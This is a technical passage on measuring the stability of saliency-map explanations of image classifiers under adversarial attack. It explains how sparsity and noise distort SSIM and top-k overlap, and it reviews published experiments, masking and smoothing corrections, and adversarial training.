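Sparsity is most likely to mislead when a study compares SSIM between models. Suppose that after an attack, the non-empty windows have an average SSIM of 0.3 for each of two models. If 20 per cent of the windows are empty in the first model's maps, its SSIM is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$. If 70 per cent are empty in the second model's maps, its SSIM is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.79$. The attack changed the salient parts of both models' maps equally, but the second model's explanations seem much more stable.

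Adversarial training can create such a difference. The network is trained on adversarially altered images so that it learns to resist them. Studies often test whether this training also makes saliency maps more stable. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, found that it makes them sparser. The average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps rose by 0.06 for handwritten digits and for pictures of clothing, and by 0.081 for CIFAR-10's small photographs. The paper reports increases rather than the index values themselves because a digit's black background makes its map sparse under any kind of training.

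A higher SSIM after adversarial training could therefore come partly from emptier maps, but it could also reflect explanations that are more stable. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for single-layer networks with common training objectives, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for unstable Integrated Gradients explanations. In these networks, adversarial training also shrinks the weights of features that have little to do with the label, so it makes explanations both sparser and more stable. The proof does not cover deep networks.

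*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found higher sparsity and higher SSIM after adversarial training, but did not adjust SSIM for sparsity. Sparsity is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since SSIM also improved on a set of larger photographs where the Gini index of the gradient maps rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

Comparing each model's scores after an attack with its scores for maps of different photographs helps to separate the two explanations. If maps of different photographs have an SSIM of 0.75 in the sparser model, a score of 0.79 after an attack is poor. The same score would be good in a model whose maps of different photographs have an SSIM of 0.2.

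### What sparsity does to peak overlap

Empty windows do not affect peak overlap, but sparsity still distorts it because the top $k$ may consist mostly of pixels with very low saliency, even without ties among the zeros.

Suppose 50 pixels hold 95 per cent of a map's importance and $k$ is 1,000. If an attack moves these 50 pixels to the other side of the image and leaves the next 950 in place, the overlap is 0.95, even though nearly all the importance has moved. If the attack leaves the 50 in place and scatters the faint 950 at random, the overlap is about 0.07, even though the explanation is essentially the same.

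Peak overlap at a fixed $k$ therefore measures different things in different models. The top 1,000 pixels might hold nearly all the importance in an adversarially trained network's maps and only a fifth of it in an ordinary network's. Reporting the share of importance held by the top $k$ pixels shows this difference. If far fewer than $k$ pixels already hold close to 100 per cent of the importance, $k$ is too large for that map.

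### Leaving out the empty windows

The most direct way to correct SSIM for sparse maps is to average only the windows that contain some saliency. *WildRayZer* (2026), a system that generates new views of scenes with moving objects, uses a similar masked SSIM to score moving and static regions separately. It computes local SSIM scores for the whole image, shrinks the mask to the size of the score array, and averages the scores inside the mask.

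Setting everything outside the mask to zero before computing SSIM would create more empty windows, each with a score of 1, and so increase the distortion the mask is supposed to remove.

The mask should cover the salient regions of both maps. Suppose an attack leaves the original block in place and adds a second, equally bright one elsewhere. If the mask covers only the windows that touch the original block, SSIM is 1 despite the new block. If it covers the windows that touch either block, SSIM is about 0.5.

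The following function computes SSIM only over windows in which at least one map exceeds a small threshold. It also returns the share of windows it left out.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.ndimage import maximum_filter
from skimage.metrics import structural_similarity

def ssim_without_empty_windows(a, b, win=7, threshold=0.01):
    _, local = structural_similarity(a, b, data_range=1.0,
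                                     win_size=win, full=True)
    filled = maximum_filter(np.maximum(a, b), size=win) > threshold
    r = win // 2
    local, filled = local[r:-r, r:-r], filled[r:-r, r:-r]
    return local[filled].mean(), 1 - filled.mean()
```

For the two-block maps, it returns almost exactly 0 and 0.94. It takes positive or absolute values between 0 and 1, and the score is undefined if both maps are blank.

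Ashesh and colleagues argue against cutting out the background of microscope images, because an artefact there should count against the result. A mask based on both maps avoids most of this problem, since it includes any new feature brighter than the threshold. But a threshold of 0 would keep nearly every window, because raw gradient maps have few exact zeros, and a high threshold would hide a widespread but faint change. Reporting the score inside and outside the mask makes such a change visible. *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) recommends a similar breakdown for medical scans, with separate regions for edges, bright spots and background, because two images can have a similar overall SSIM but differ markedly in the regions that matter.

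### Weighting the windows

Weighting each window by its importance in both maps needs no threshold. Empty windows get a weight of zero, and the two-block maps again score almost 0. The weighted sum has to be divided by the sum of the weights, as in the general formula for weighted averages in *A Comparative Study of Quality and Content-Based Spatial Pooling Strategies* (Temel and AlRegib, 2015). If it were divided by the number of windows, two identical sparse maps would score near 0, because most of their windows have no weight.

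Existing weighting schemes come from research on photographs and do not always suit saliency maps. One scheme that Temel and AlRegib tested gives more weight to windows whose pixels vary more in either image. It gives no weight to empty windows, but also none to windows inside an evenly bright region. For an evenly bright block 40 pixels wide, more than half of the 7 × 7 windows that touch it lie entirely inside it and would not count.

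*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* advises against a scheme that ignores dark windows, because it hardly improved agreement with people's ratings on two collections of photographs. That is a weak argument against using it on saliency maps, because the scheme is based on the eye's low sensitivity to distortions in dark areas, whereas dark areas of a saliency map are those to which the attribution method assigns little importance. A better reason to avoid the scheme is that its weights come from the original image alone, so it would miss a new peak in a region that used to be dark.

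Li and Armour weight individual pixels by their brightness inside the SSIM formula. This lowered the score of the two radio images from 0.9707 to between 0.9455 and 0.9635, depending on the weighting function, so most of the problem remained. They also propose an index that gives credit only where both images are bright and have similar values, and it scored the same pair at 0.0309. If each pixel is either important or unimportant, and both maps have $k$ important pixels, this index is the same as top-k overlap. For continuous values, with their constants, a difference of 0.01 between two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 removes about 99 per cent of the credit, so almost any two saliency maps would score close to 0, whether or not an adversary was involved.

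Importance weighting or a mask based on both maps is the better choice for most comparisons of saliency maps. Either makes SSIM respond to the salient regions, but can also exaggerate a slight shift in a small peak. The plain SSIM should appear beside the adjusted score, along with the share of empty windows and the Gini index of each map.

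## How noisy maps distort both scores

Empty windows usually raise SSIM, but noise lowers both SSIM and peak overlap, even if the two maps highlight the same places. Noise affects gradient maps most, because the gradient of a deep network can differ greatly between two images that look the same.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Most convolutional networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the input of such a unit crosses zero, its slope jumps between 0 and 1. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* shows why this matters for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the plain gradient map changes by at most

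$$\sup|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

where $H''$ is the curvature of the activation function $H$. If the curvature is limited, a small change in the image can change the map only slightly. ReLU has a sharp corner with infinite curvature, so the bound guarantees nothing.

These jumps have a larger effect in deeper networks. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the correlation between a network's gradients at two different inputs when the weights are random, in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. In a plain network, the correlation halves with every layer, so it is below 0.001 after ten. The correlation falls less in residual networks, whose skip connections carry a signal past each layer unchanged. With 100 layers, it is about 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how much weight each layer's contribution gets.

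The figures for plain networks probably overstate the problem for maps from before and after an attack. They apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. They also assume that only half of the units active for one input are active for the other. That may be reasonable for two unrelated photographs, but not for a photograph and a barely altered copy. If 99 per cent of the active units in each layer stay active, the same calculation gives a correlation of $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6, after 50 layers, so a change too small to see could still noticeably alter the gradient.

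Taking a derivative also amplifies fine detail, as Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) show in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Small, rapid variations in the class score can therefore dominate a gradient map.

The ripples count as noise only if the network doesn't use them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain reflects the network's reliance on fine detail. In one comparison, training with a rounded version of ReLU lowered the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps, a measure of how fine-grained they are, from 0.390 to 0.202. The attribution method was the same, so much of the grain came from the network. But fine variation that changes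 with every slight alteration of the image lowers SSIM whether or not the network relies on it.

### Why random maps get the lowest SSIM

Binder and colleagues prove that a map of pure noise gets almost the lowest SSIM possible. Their Theorem 1 takes two maps whose means in a window are fixed and whose covariance is not negative. The expected absolute value of SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is no higher than

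$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The covariance appears only in the numerator of SSIM, so setting it to zero leaves only $C_2$ in that factor. The luminance part cannot exceed 1, so SSIM is at most $C_2/(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)$. For maps between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each window, this bound is about 0.04.

The theorem compares maps with the same variances, and it describes expected values. In a single window of the standard size, two independent noise maps typically have a correlation of around 0.2, positive or negative. These chance correlations largely cancel out when averaged over a whole map. Negative covariance can push SSIM below zero, but two maps of the same image rarely have opposite patterns throughout.

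Adebayo and colleagues measured such scores using saliency maps for 50 ImageNet photographs. They compared the maps with random masks, and the random masks with each other.

| Comparison | Average SSIM |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient and Gaussian noise | 0.00027 |
| Integrated Gradients and Gaussian noise | 0.00018 |
| Gradient-times-input and Gaussian noise | 0.00023 |
| Two masks of Gaussian noise | 0.00023 |
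| Two masks of uniform noise | 0.00076 |

SSIM is no higher between a real saliency map and a random mask than between two random masks. The values are even lower than expected from the bound, partly because signed maps have window means near zero, which also makes SSIM's luminance term small on average. Two masks of positive noise would score slightly higher, but still close to zero.

Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared error between maps that have each been divided by their root second moment. If their means are near zero, two unrelated maps have a mean squared error of 2, the largest possible without negative covariance. When the researchers replaced some of the network's weights with random values, the error for plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps came close to 2.

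### How equal parts of signal and noise give an SSIM of 0.5

Most gradient maps are neither pure noise nor free of it. Suppose that both maps contain the same signal $S$, but each has its own independent noise:

$$A = S + N_1, \qquad B = S + N_2$$

Let the signal have variance $\sigma_S^2$ within a window and the noise have variance $\sigma_N^2$ in each map. Each map then has a variance of $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2$. Because the two noise terms have nothing to do with each other or with the signal, the covariance is just $\sigma_S^2$. The means are nearly equal, so the luminance part is close to 1, and

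$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma_S^2 + C_2}{2\sigma_S^2 + 2\sigma_N^2 + C_2} \approx \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

SSIM is therefore roughly the signal's share of the variance. If signal and noise have equal variance, SSIM is 0.5 even though the signal is identical in both maps. That score doesn't mean that half of the explanation has disappeared.

The noise in a gradient map differs from ordinary measurement error in one respect. Computing the plain gradient twice for the same image gives the same map, speckle included, and an SSIM of 1. The speckle changes only when the image or the model changes. After a very small change, the old and new noise may still have a correlation $\rho$, which gives

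$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \rho\,\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

With equal variances and $\rho = 0.5$, SSIM is 0.75. A non-adversarial change of the same size also alters the speckle, so measuring SSIM after such a change shows how far the score falls without an adversary.

SSIM computes these variances within a window, so noise lowers the score especially for broad, smooth patterns. Suppose a map's importance rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 pixels, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Over those 100 pixels, the signal has 33 times the variance of the noise, so the pattern is clear in the heatmap. But within the standard window, the signal's standard deviation is about 0.015, less than a third of the noise's. Two maps with this same signal and independent noise therefore have an SSIM of only about 0.2.

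### How noise reorders the top pixels

Noise changes peak overlap only if it changes which pixels are in the top $k$. If the top $k$ pixels all have values near 0.9 and every other pixel is below 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is too small to move any of them out of the top $k$, so the overlap is 1.

It is a different matter if many pixels have values close to the cut. Suppose that the cut is at 0.49, and two pixels have true values of 0.50 and 0.48. With the same noise on both, their order reverses in 24 per cent of cases. Across a whole map, the expected number of pixels that are in the first top $k$ but not in the second is about

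$$0.56 \times \sigma_N \times d$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels per unit of value near the cut. In a 224 × 224 map with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, $d$ is 50,176. Noise of 0.02 therefore replaces about 566 of the 2,509 pixels in the top 5 per cent, and the overlap falls to 0.77. If the values are well mixed across the map, SSIM is still above 0.99, so peak overlap can be the more sensitive of the two scores.

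Both scores fall as noise increases. The next table gives the expected scores at several noise levels. These values hold if signal and noise are normally distributed, neighbouring pixels are independent, and SSIM's stabilising constants are left out.

| Standard deviation of noise relative to signal | SSIM | Overlap of the top 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
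| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Chance alone gives an overlap of 0.05. In the row with equal signal and noise, about three quarters of the top pixels change, although the true importance of every pixel is the same in both maps. The following simulation reproduces that row, using the function `top_k_overlap` defined earlier:

```python
import numpy as np
from skimage.metrics import structural_similarity

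rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def noise():
    return 0.1 * rng.standard_normal((224, 224))

signal = 0.5 + noise()
before, after = signal + noise(), signal + noise()
print(structural_similarity(before, after, data_range=1.0))  # about 0.5
print(top_k_overlap(before, after, k=2509))                  # about 0.24
```

The simulated signal has no bright object. In a map with a compact peak well above the noise, the overlap would be higher for the same SSIM.

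### Noise in randomisation tests and under attack

A low SSIM counts against a method when researchers attack the input and expect the explanation to stay the same, but in its favour in the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, where the explanation should change. Noise lowers SSIM in both tests, so a noisy method can look both fragile under attack and sensitive to the model's weights.

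For example, suppose an attack leaves the signal in a map unchanged, and randomising part of the network halves the covariance between the old and new signals. A method without noise scores 1 under attack and 0.5 after randomisation. A method with the same signal and an equal amount of noise scores 0.5 and 0.25. The noise makes the method look less robust to the attack and more sensitive to randomisation, although the method is no more or less informative about what the network does.

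Binder and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in three real networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They ran the randomisation test from the output layer down, with SSIM as the measure. They also tested faithfulness by occlusion, blurring each map's 30 highest-ranked patches one after another and recording how far the predicted probability fell.

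The two tests ranked the methods very differently. Guided Backpropagation again did poorly in the randomisation test, but in the occlusion test it clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also clearly beat those three methods in the occlusion test. LRP passes the class score backward through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

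Noise is only part of Binder and colleagues' explanation. Resetting the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and features that respond strongly there tend to stay influential. Skip connections also carry information past the reset weights. In a ResNet-34, the raw class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals after the researchers reset a single layer, so a faithful map should have stayed partly the same. The occlusion test also has a weakness, because its result depends on what replaces the patches. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but that it should not be used to rank methods that pass.

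Hedström and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image, for both the original and the randomised network, before computing SSIM. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods but hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP, as expected if noise had been keeping the gradient methods' scores low.

However, averaging reduced the largest difference between methods by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Some noise may have survived the averaging, but most of the difference probably has other causes.

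One of these causes raises SSIM instead of lowering it. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which leaves traces of the photograph in its maps. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this multiplication and randomised an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, SSIM was only about half as high as with the multiplication. The experiment used very few images, but the mechanism also applies under attack. The photograph is almost the same before and after an imperceptible change, so its traces make the two maps more alike even if the gradients are unrelated.

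### Averaging the maps of noisy copies

SmoothGrad is the obvious remedy. If the noise in $n$ copies is independent, averaging their maps divides its variance by $n$:

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2/n}$$

When signal and noise are equal, SSIM rises from 0.5 to 0.91 with 10 copies and to 0.98 with 50. Further copies can add little, which fits what Smilkov and colleagues observed: maps barely changed beyond 50. Hedström and colleagues found that their scores also levelled off at around that number. In real networks, the noise in different copies is partly correlated, so the gain is usually smaller than the one calculated from the formula.

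The averaged map explains a slightly different function from the plain gradient map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that averaging signed gradients over noisy copies gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. If an attack changes the gradient only very close to the altered image, most of the noisy copies fall outside that region and the change disappears from the average, though a user would still see it in the plain gradient map. Hedström and colleagues warn that removing noise before an evaluation may give results that do not represent the method people use.

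*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad simply smooths the gradient. It describes the result as roughly the plain gradient map plus a series of higher-derivative terms. For a smooth function, this series is another way to write the local average of the gradient, so the two descriptions are compatible. In a ReLU network, however, the higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the series would wrongly imply that SmoothGrad changes nothing.

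The amount of noise that SmoothGrad adds also determines which details remain. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour analysed a version that averages squared gradients. It weights each frequency $\omega$ in the model's response by

$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The first factor comes from taking the gradient and favours fine detail, and the second comes from the averaging and suppresses it. The weight is greatest at $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasises. They prove that two noise levels can give contradictory rankings of pixels for the same model and image. Anyone who tries several levels and reports the one with the highest SSIM has chosen the result, so the level should be fixed in advance and be the same for both maps.

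How much averaging removes depends on the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency of the maps from 0.390 to 0.286 in a plain convolutional network, but only from 0.263 to 0.247 in a ResNet-50, and hardly changed it in a vision transformer. They call this change in frequency the explanation gap and use it to measure lost faithfulness. The measure is indirect, because removing speckle that has no bearing on the prediction would also produce a gap. But it shows that the same SmoothGrad settings can alter one network's maps far more than another's.

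Smoothing can also make an attack harder. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) altered images to try to make their maps match a chosen target map. With smoothed explanations, the altered maps had a lower SSIM with the target, and the changes to the images were more visible. SSIM here compares the altered map with the attacker's target rather than with the original map, so a low score means the attack failed.

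### Blurring the maps

Blurring each finished map takes less computation because it needs no extra passes through the network. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $b$ pixels divides the variance of independent pixel noise by about $4\pi b^2$, which is roughly 50 for $b = 2$. For the example map that rises from 0 to 1 over 100 pixels, this blur would raise SSIM from about 0.2 to more than 0.9.

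But blurring can also raise the SSIM of unrelated maps, because it leaves so little variation that the stabilising constants dominate. For two maps of independent noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the same blur raises SSIM from about 0.04 to about 0.86. Averaging has a similar effect, giving an SSIM of about 0.69 when each map is the average of 50 such noise maps. Scaling the smoothed maps back to the full value range largely prevents this, so it is better to smooth before scaling. It also helps to check that maps of different photographs still have a low SSIM after the same steps.

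Blurring also erases real differences that are finer than the blur. A peak that moves by two pixels hardly affects SSIM after a blur of four pixels, although such a shift can matter in a medical scan. The blur also changes which pixels are in the top $k$, because it dims isolated bright pixels more than broad patches. If the network relies on a few scattered pixels, as Smilkov and colleagues consider possible, blurring removes evidence that the map should show.

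Another approach, proposed in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, is to smooth the network itself by adding a Gaussian filter to an early layer and combining it with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone raised SSIM but made the maps change more relative to the change in the model's output. For plain gradients on pictures of clothing, this relative change rose from 11.0 to 13.1 (lower is better), and adding the filter reduced it to 11.8. On larger photographs, however, the network with the filter was right only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the ordinary network. It is also a different model, so its stable maps do not show whether an attack changed the original model's explanations.

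For an existing model, the most informative approach is to compute both scores on the raw maps and again on smoothed ones. If SSIM is 0.5 on the raw maps and 0.95 on the smoothed ones, while smoothed maps of different photographs score far lower, the attack has mostly rearranged the maps' fine texture. If SSIM stays near 0.5 after smoothing, the broad pattern has changed as well.

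## What experiments have measured under attack

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced attacks on saliency maps in 2017. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly, and attacked their plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps. DeepLIFT divides the class score among the pixels by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference image. The attack program altered each photograph in 300 small steps, with a limit on how far any pixel value could move. Among the images produced along the way that kept their predicted class, it selected the one whose map had changed most. The scores therefore describe the worst case the program could find, not the usual effect of a change of that size.

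The experiments measured how much the saliency maps changed using top-k overlap and Spearman rank correlation, which can give very different results. If an attack swaps the 1,000 most salient pixels of a 224 × 224 map with the 1,000 least salient, the top-1,000 overlap falls to 0, but the rank correlation is still about 0.77 because the other 48,176 pixels keep their ranks.

Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues brought SSIM into such attacks in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Instead of merely disrupting a map, they tried to turn it into another map of their choice, such as the map of a cat for a photograph of a dog. If $h$ is the map, $g$ the network's output and $h^t$ the target map, they looked for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

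$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the output from changing, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight. In a ReLU network the gradient of the first term is often zero, so it gives the search no direction. To avoid this, both groups replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus during the search, then tested the altered image on the original network.

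The attack worked for all six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images per method. No predicted class changed, and the maps closely resembled their targets by SSIM, correlation and mean squared error, which are reported as box plots. The SSIM scores depend on the value range used to compute them, because Dombrowski and colleagues scaled each map to sum to 1. The average pixel of such a map is about 0.00002, so with a value range of 1, SSIM's stabilising constants would far outweigh the terms computed from the data, and almost any two maps would score close to 1.

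Dombrowski and colleagues also explain why the attack is possible. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface doesn't change the output, but it changes the gradient's direction wherever the surface curves. They prove that this change is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Computing the map with a smoother activation function reduces the curvature, and in their tests this brought back the original map. This method needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

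An adversary who controls the model has even more freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but has a gradient map close to the target. Realistic images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The outputs on these images determine the gradient only along those directions, so the adversary can choose its other components.

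### Which two images does the SSIM compare?

Attack papers use SSIM for three different comparisons, and a high score means something different in each.

| Images compared | Meaning of a high SSIM |
|---|---|
| The input before and after the attack | The alteration is hard to see |
| The map before and after the attack | The map has changed little |
| The altered map and the attacker's target map | The attacker got the intended map |

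A successful attack on an explanation has a high SSIM between the original and altered inputs but a low SSIM between their saliency maps. A reader who mistakes the input score for the map score will think that the explanation barely changed.

The only SSIM values reported for the EXIAA attack of Pesce and colleagues compare input images, and could easily be mistaken for comparisons of saliency maps. The attack takes an image of the class that the network ranks second most likely and faintly blends its most salient pixels into the original. Pesce and colleagues measure the change in the map by summing the absolute differences between the two maps and dividing by the total of the original map. The result, given as a percentage, cannot be converted to SSIM or peak overlap. It is 100 if the map vanishes, and 200 if the map keeps its total but moves to entirely different pixels.

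Their comparison with Gaussian noise is more informative than the percentages alone. With a blending weight of 0.15 and the top 20 per cent of positive features, the attack changed plain gradient maps on a vision transformer by 119 per cent, while noise changed them by 75 per cent. On ResNet-18, the attack changed them by 82 per cent and noise by 74 per cent, so most of that change did not require an adversary. At the weakest setting, noise changed ResNet-18's maps slightly more than the attack did (15.1 against 11.5 per cent) when the maps came from another method, DeepLIFT SHAP.

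### Medical images under attack and under ordinary corruption

The most detailed published SSIM values for attacked maps come from Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested eight networks on skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal scans, all at 224 × 224 pixels. Their attack reduces the importance of the originally most salient pixels, keeps the predicted class, and changes no pixel value by more than 2/255. They attacked 100 images per attribution method and kept only positive attributions in the maps.

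They also corrupted whole test sets with lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, all of which occur in practice. The table shows the mean SSIM for ResNet-50 on skin lesion images. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, SSIM | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++, SSIM | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy of the network | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

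The two methods have similar scores in the first column, but lower contrast, which hardly affected accuracy, left the Grad-CAM++ maps almost intact, so the damage to them was specific to the attack. SmoothGrad maps scored the same whatever happened to the image, so their SSIM of 0.62 is not evidence that the attack changed them. The scores may be so similar partly because SmoothGrad adds random noise, which makes two maps of the same image differ unless the software reuses the same random numbers. The attack may also have been weak against SmoothGrad.

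Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks under attack. Their SSIM results support this, but their other two measures rank the remaining methods differently. One is the Euclidean distance between the maps. The other, convolution density agreement, averages each map over 3 × 3 pixels, scales it to sum to 1, and subtracts the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two maps, a standard distance between probability distributions, from 1. For the same network and skin lesions, plain gradient maps had an agreement of 0.75 and an SSIM of 0.29, while Grad-CAM++ had a lower agreement, 0.62, but a higher SSIM.

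Repetto and colleagues interpret the high agreement of plain gradient maps as a sign that their overall structure survived. The measure is sensibly meant to tolerate small shifts, which reduce top-k overlap, but it also gives high scores to diffuse maps that are unrelated. Two unrelated maps of random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an agreement of about 0.99, because averaging makes both nearly uniform. Their SSIM would be close to 0. Real gradient maps are less uniform, so unrelated ones would score lower, but two maps with an agreement of 0.75 could still have little in common.

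SSIM may overstate how stable the explanations are for retinal scans. After the attack, DeepLIFT maps from ResNet-50 had an SSIM of 0.73 for retinal scans and 0.47 for skin lesions, but agreement was slightly lower for the retinal scans, at 0.58 against 0.62. DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt showed the same pattern. Empty windows are a likely reason for the higher SSIM, because retinal scans have large dark areas and DeepLIFT gives little importance to pixels that match its reference image. Measuring the share of empty windows in each map would show whether they are the cause.

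### Fooled models with steady maps

An attacker can also change the prediction while trying to keep the map unchanged. In experiments on chest radiographs, researchers did this to two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, for five conditions and seven attribution methods. They measured the networks' performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The attack lowered the AUC from between 0.83 and 0.93 to at most 0.12, so the networks ranked most such pairs in the wrong order. The SSIM between the maps before and after the attack was between 0.74 and 0.92.

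A small alteration $\delta$ changes the class score $g$ by about $\delta \cdot \nabla g$ and the gradient map by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A step along the gradient therefore changes the score quickly but barely changes the map where the curvature is low. In that case, a radiologist would see a wrong diagnosis with almost the same heatmap as before.

The attacker searched for images whose maps stay still when the prediction flips, so these results do not show that maps usually do. It is also unclear how little change an SSIM of 0.8 represents. In the same study, the reverse attack kept the AUC and moved the map to a chosen target. The altered plain gradient maps matched their targets with an SSIM of 0.94, so the attack succeeded almost completely. Yet their SSIM with the original maps was between 0.37 and 0.69, depending on the condition. For pleural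 effusion on ResNet-152, the SSIM with the original map was 0.82 when the attacker held the map in place and 0.68 when it was replaced.

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, used ordinary attacks that pay no attention to the map. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel one step in the direction that increases the network's error, and the basic iterative method (BIM) does this repeatedly in smaller steps. On 189 ImageNet photographs, they reduced the accuracy of an EfficientNet from 89.9 per cent to 58.7 and 45.5 per cent respectively. The explanations seemed hardly affected:

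| IoU of the top 15 per cent of pixels with the object | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.7% | 33.7% | 32.8% |
| LIME | 24.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 19.8% | 19.6% | 19.5% |

However, these figures compare each map with an outline of the object, not with the other map. Suppose a bird fills 30 per cent of a photograph. If the top 15 per cent of pixels cover its left half before the attack and its right half afterwards, the IoU with the bird is 50 per cent both times, although the two maps share no top pixels. Averaging over 189 photographs can also hide changes, because gains on some cancel losses on others.

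Nur and Sadat suggest that their measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the attacks, which is the safer reading. In the table, the maps stayed on the objects about as much as before, even though BIM had cut the number of correctly classified photographs from 170 to 86. A heatmap that lies on the object is therefore poor evidence that the network has recognised it.

### Training networks to have steadier maps

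Several groups have tried to make maps more stable by changing how the network learns. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia explain why adversarial training should affect gradient maps at all. If an adversary may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase in the training error $\mathcal{L}$ is approximately

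$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \delta \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1$$

Training against this adversary is thus roughly the same as penalizing the sum of the absolute gradients. Such a penalty tends to push small values to zero, which makes the maps sparse. Limiting the adversary in other ways leads to other penalties, such as one that acts on whole patches of pixels and the elastic net, which penalizes squared gradients as well as absolute ones.

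They then attacked the plain gradient maps of EfficientNet-B0 on 500 images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and plotted SSIM and top-k overlap against attack strength. Maps from ordinarily trained networks changed a lot under minor attacks, even with SmoothGrad. Maps from the adversarially trained networks changed much less by both measures.

Sparsity probably explains only part of that improvement. The penalty on absolute gradients gave the sparsest maps, with a Gini index of up to 0.66, compared with 0.47 for ordinary training. The patch penalty gave a Gini index of 0.49 to 0.53, yet its maps were slightly more robust. Some of the overlap is also expected by chance. When $k$ is 40 per cent of the non-zero pixels, correcting for chance reduces an overlap of 0.5 to 0.17.

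A separate test by Gong and colleagues produced one of the clearest published disagreements between the two scores. They trained pairs of networks with different starting weights and partly different data, then compared their maps. Sparsified SmoothGrad, which keeps only the strongest parts of a SmoothGrad map, had a high SSIM, which on its own would have suggested that the method was stable. But top-k overlap showed that the two networks' maps highlighted different regions. Gong and colleagues attribute the high SSIM to sparsity.

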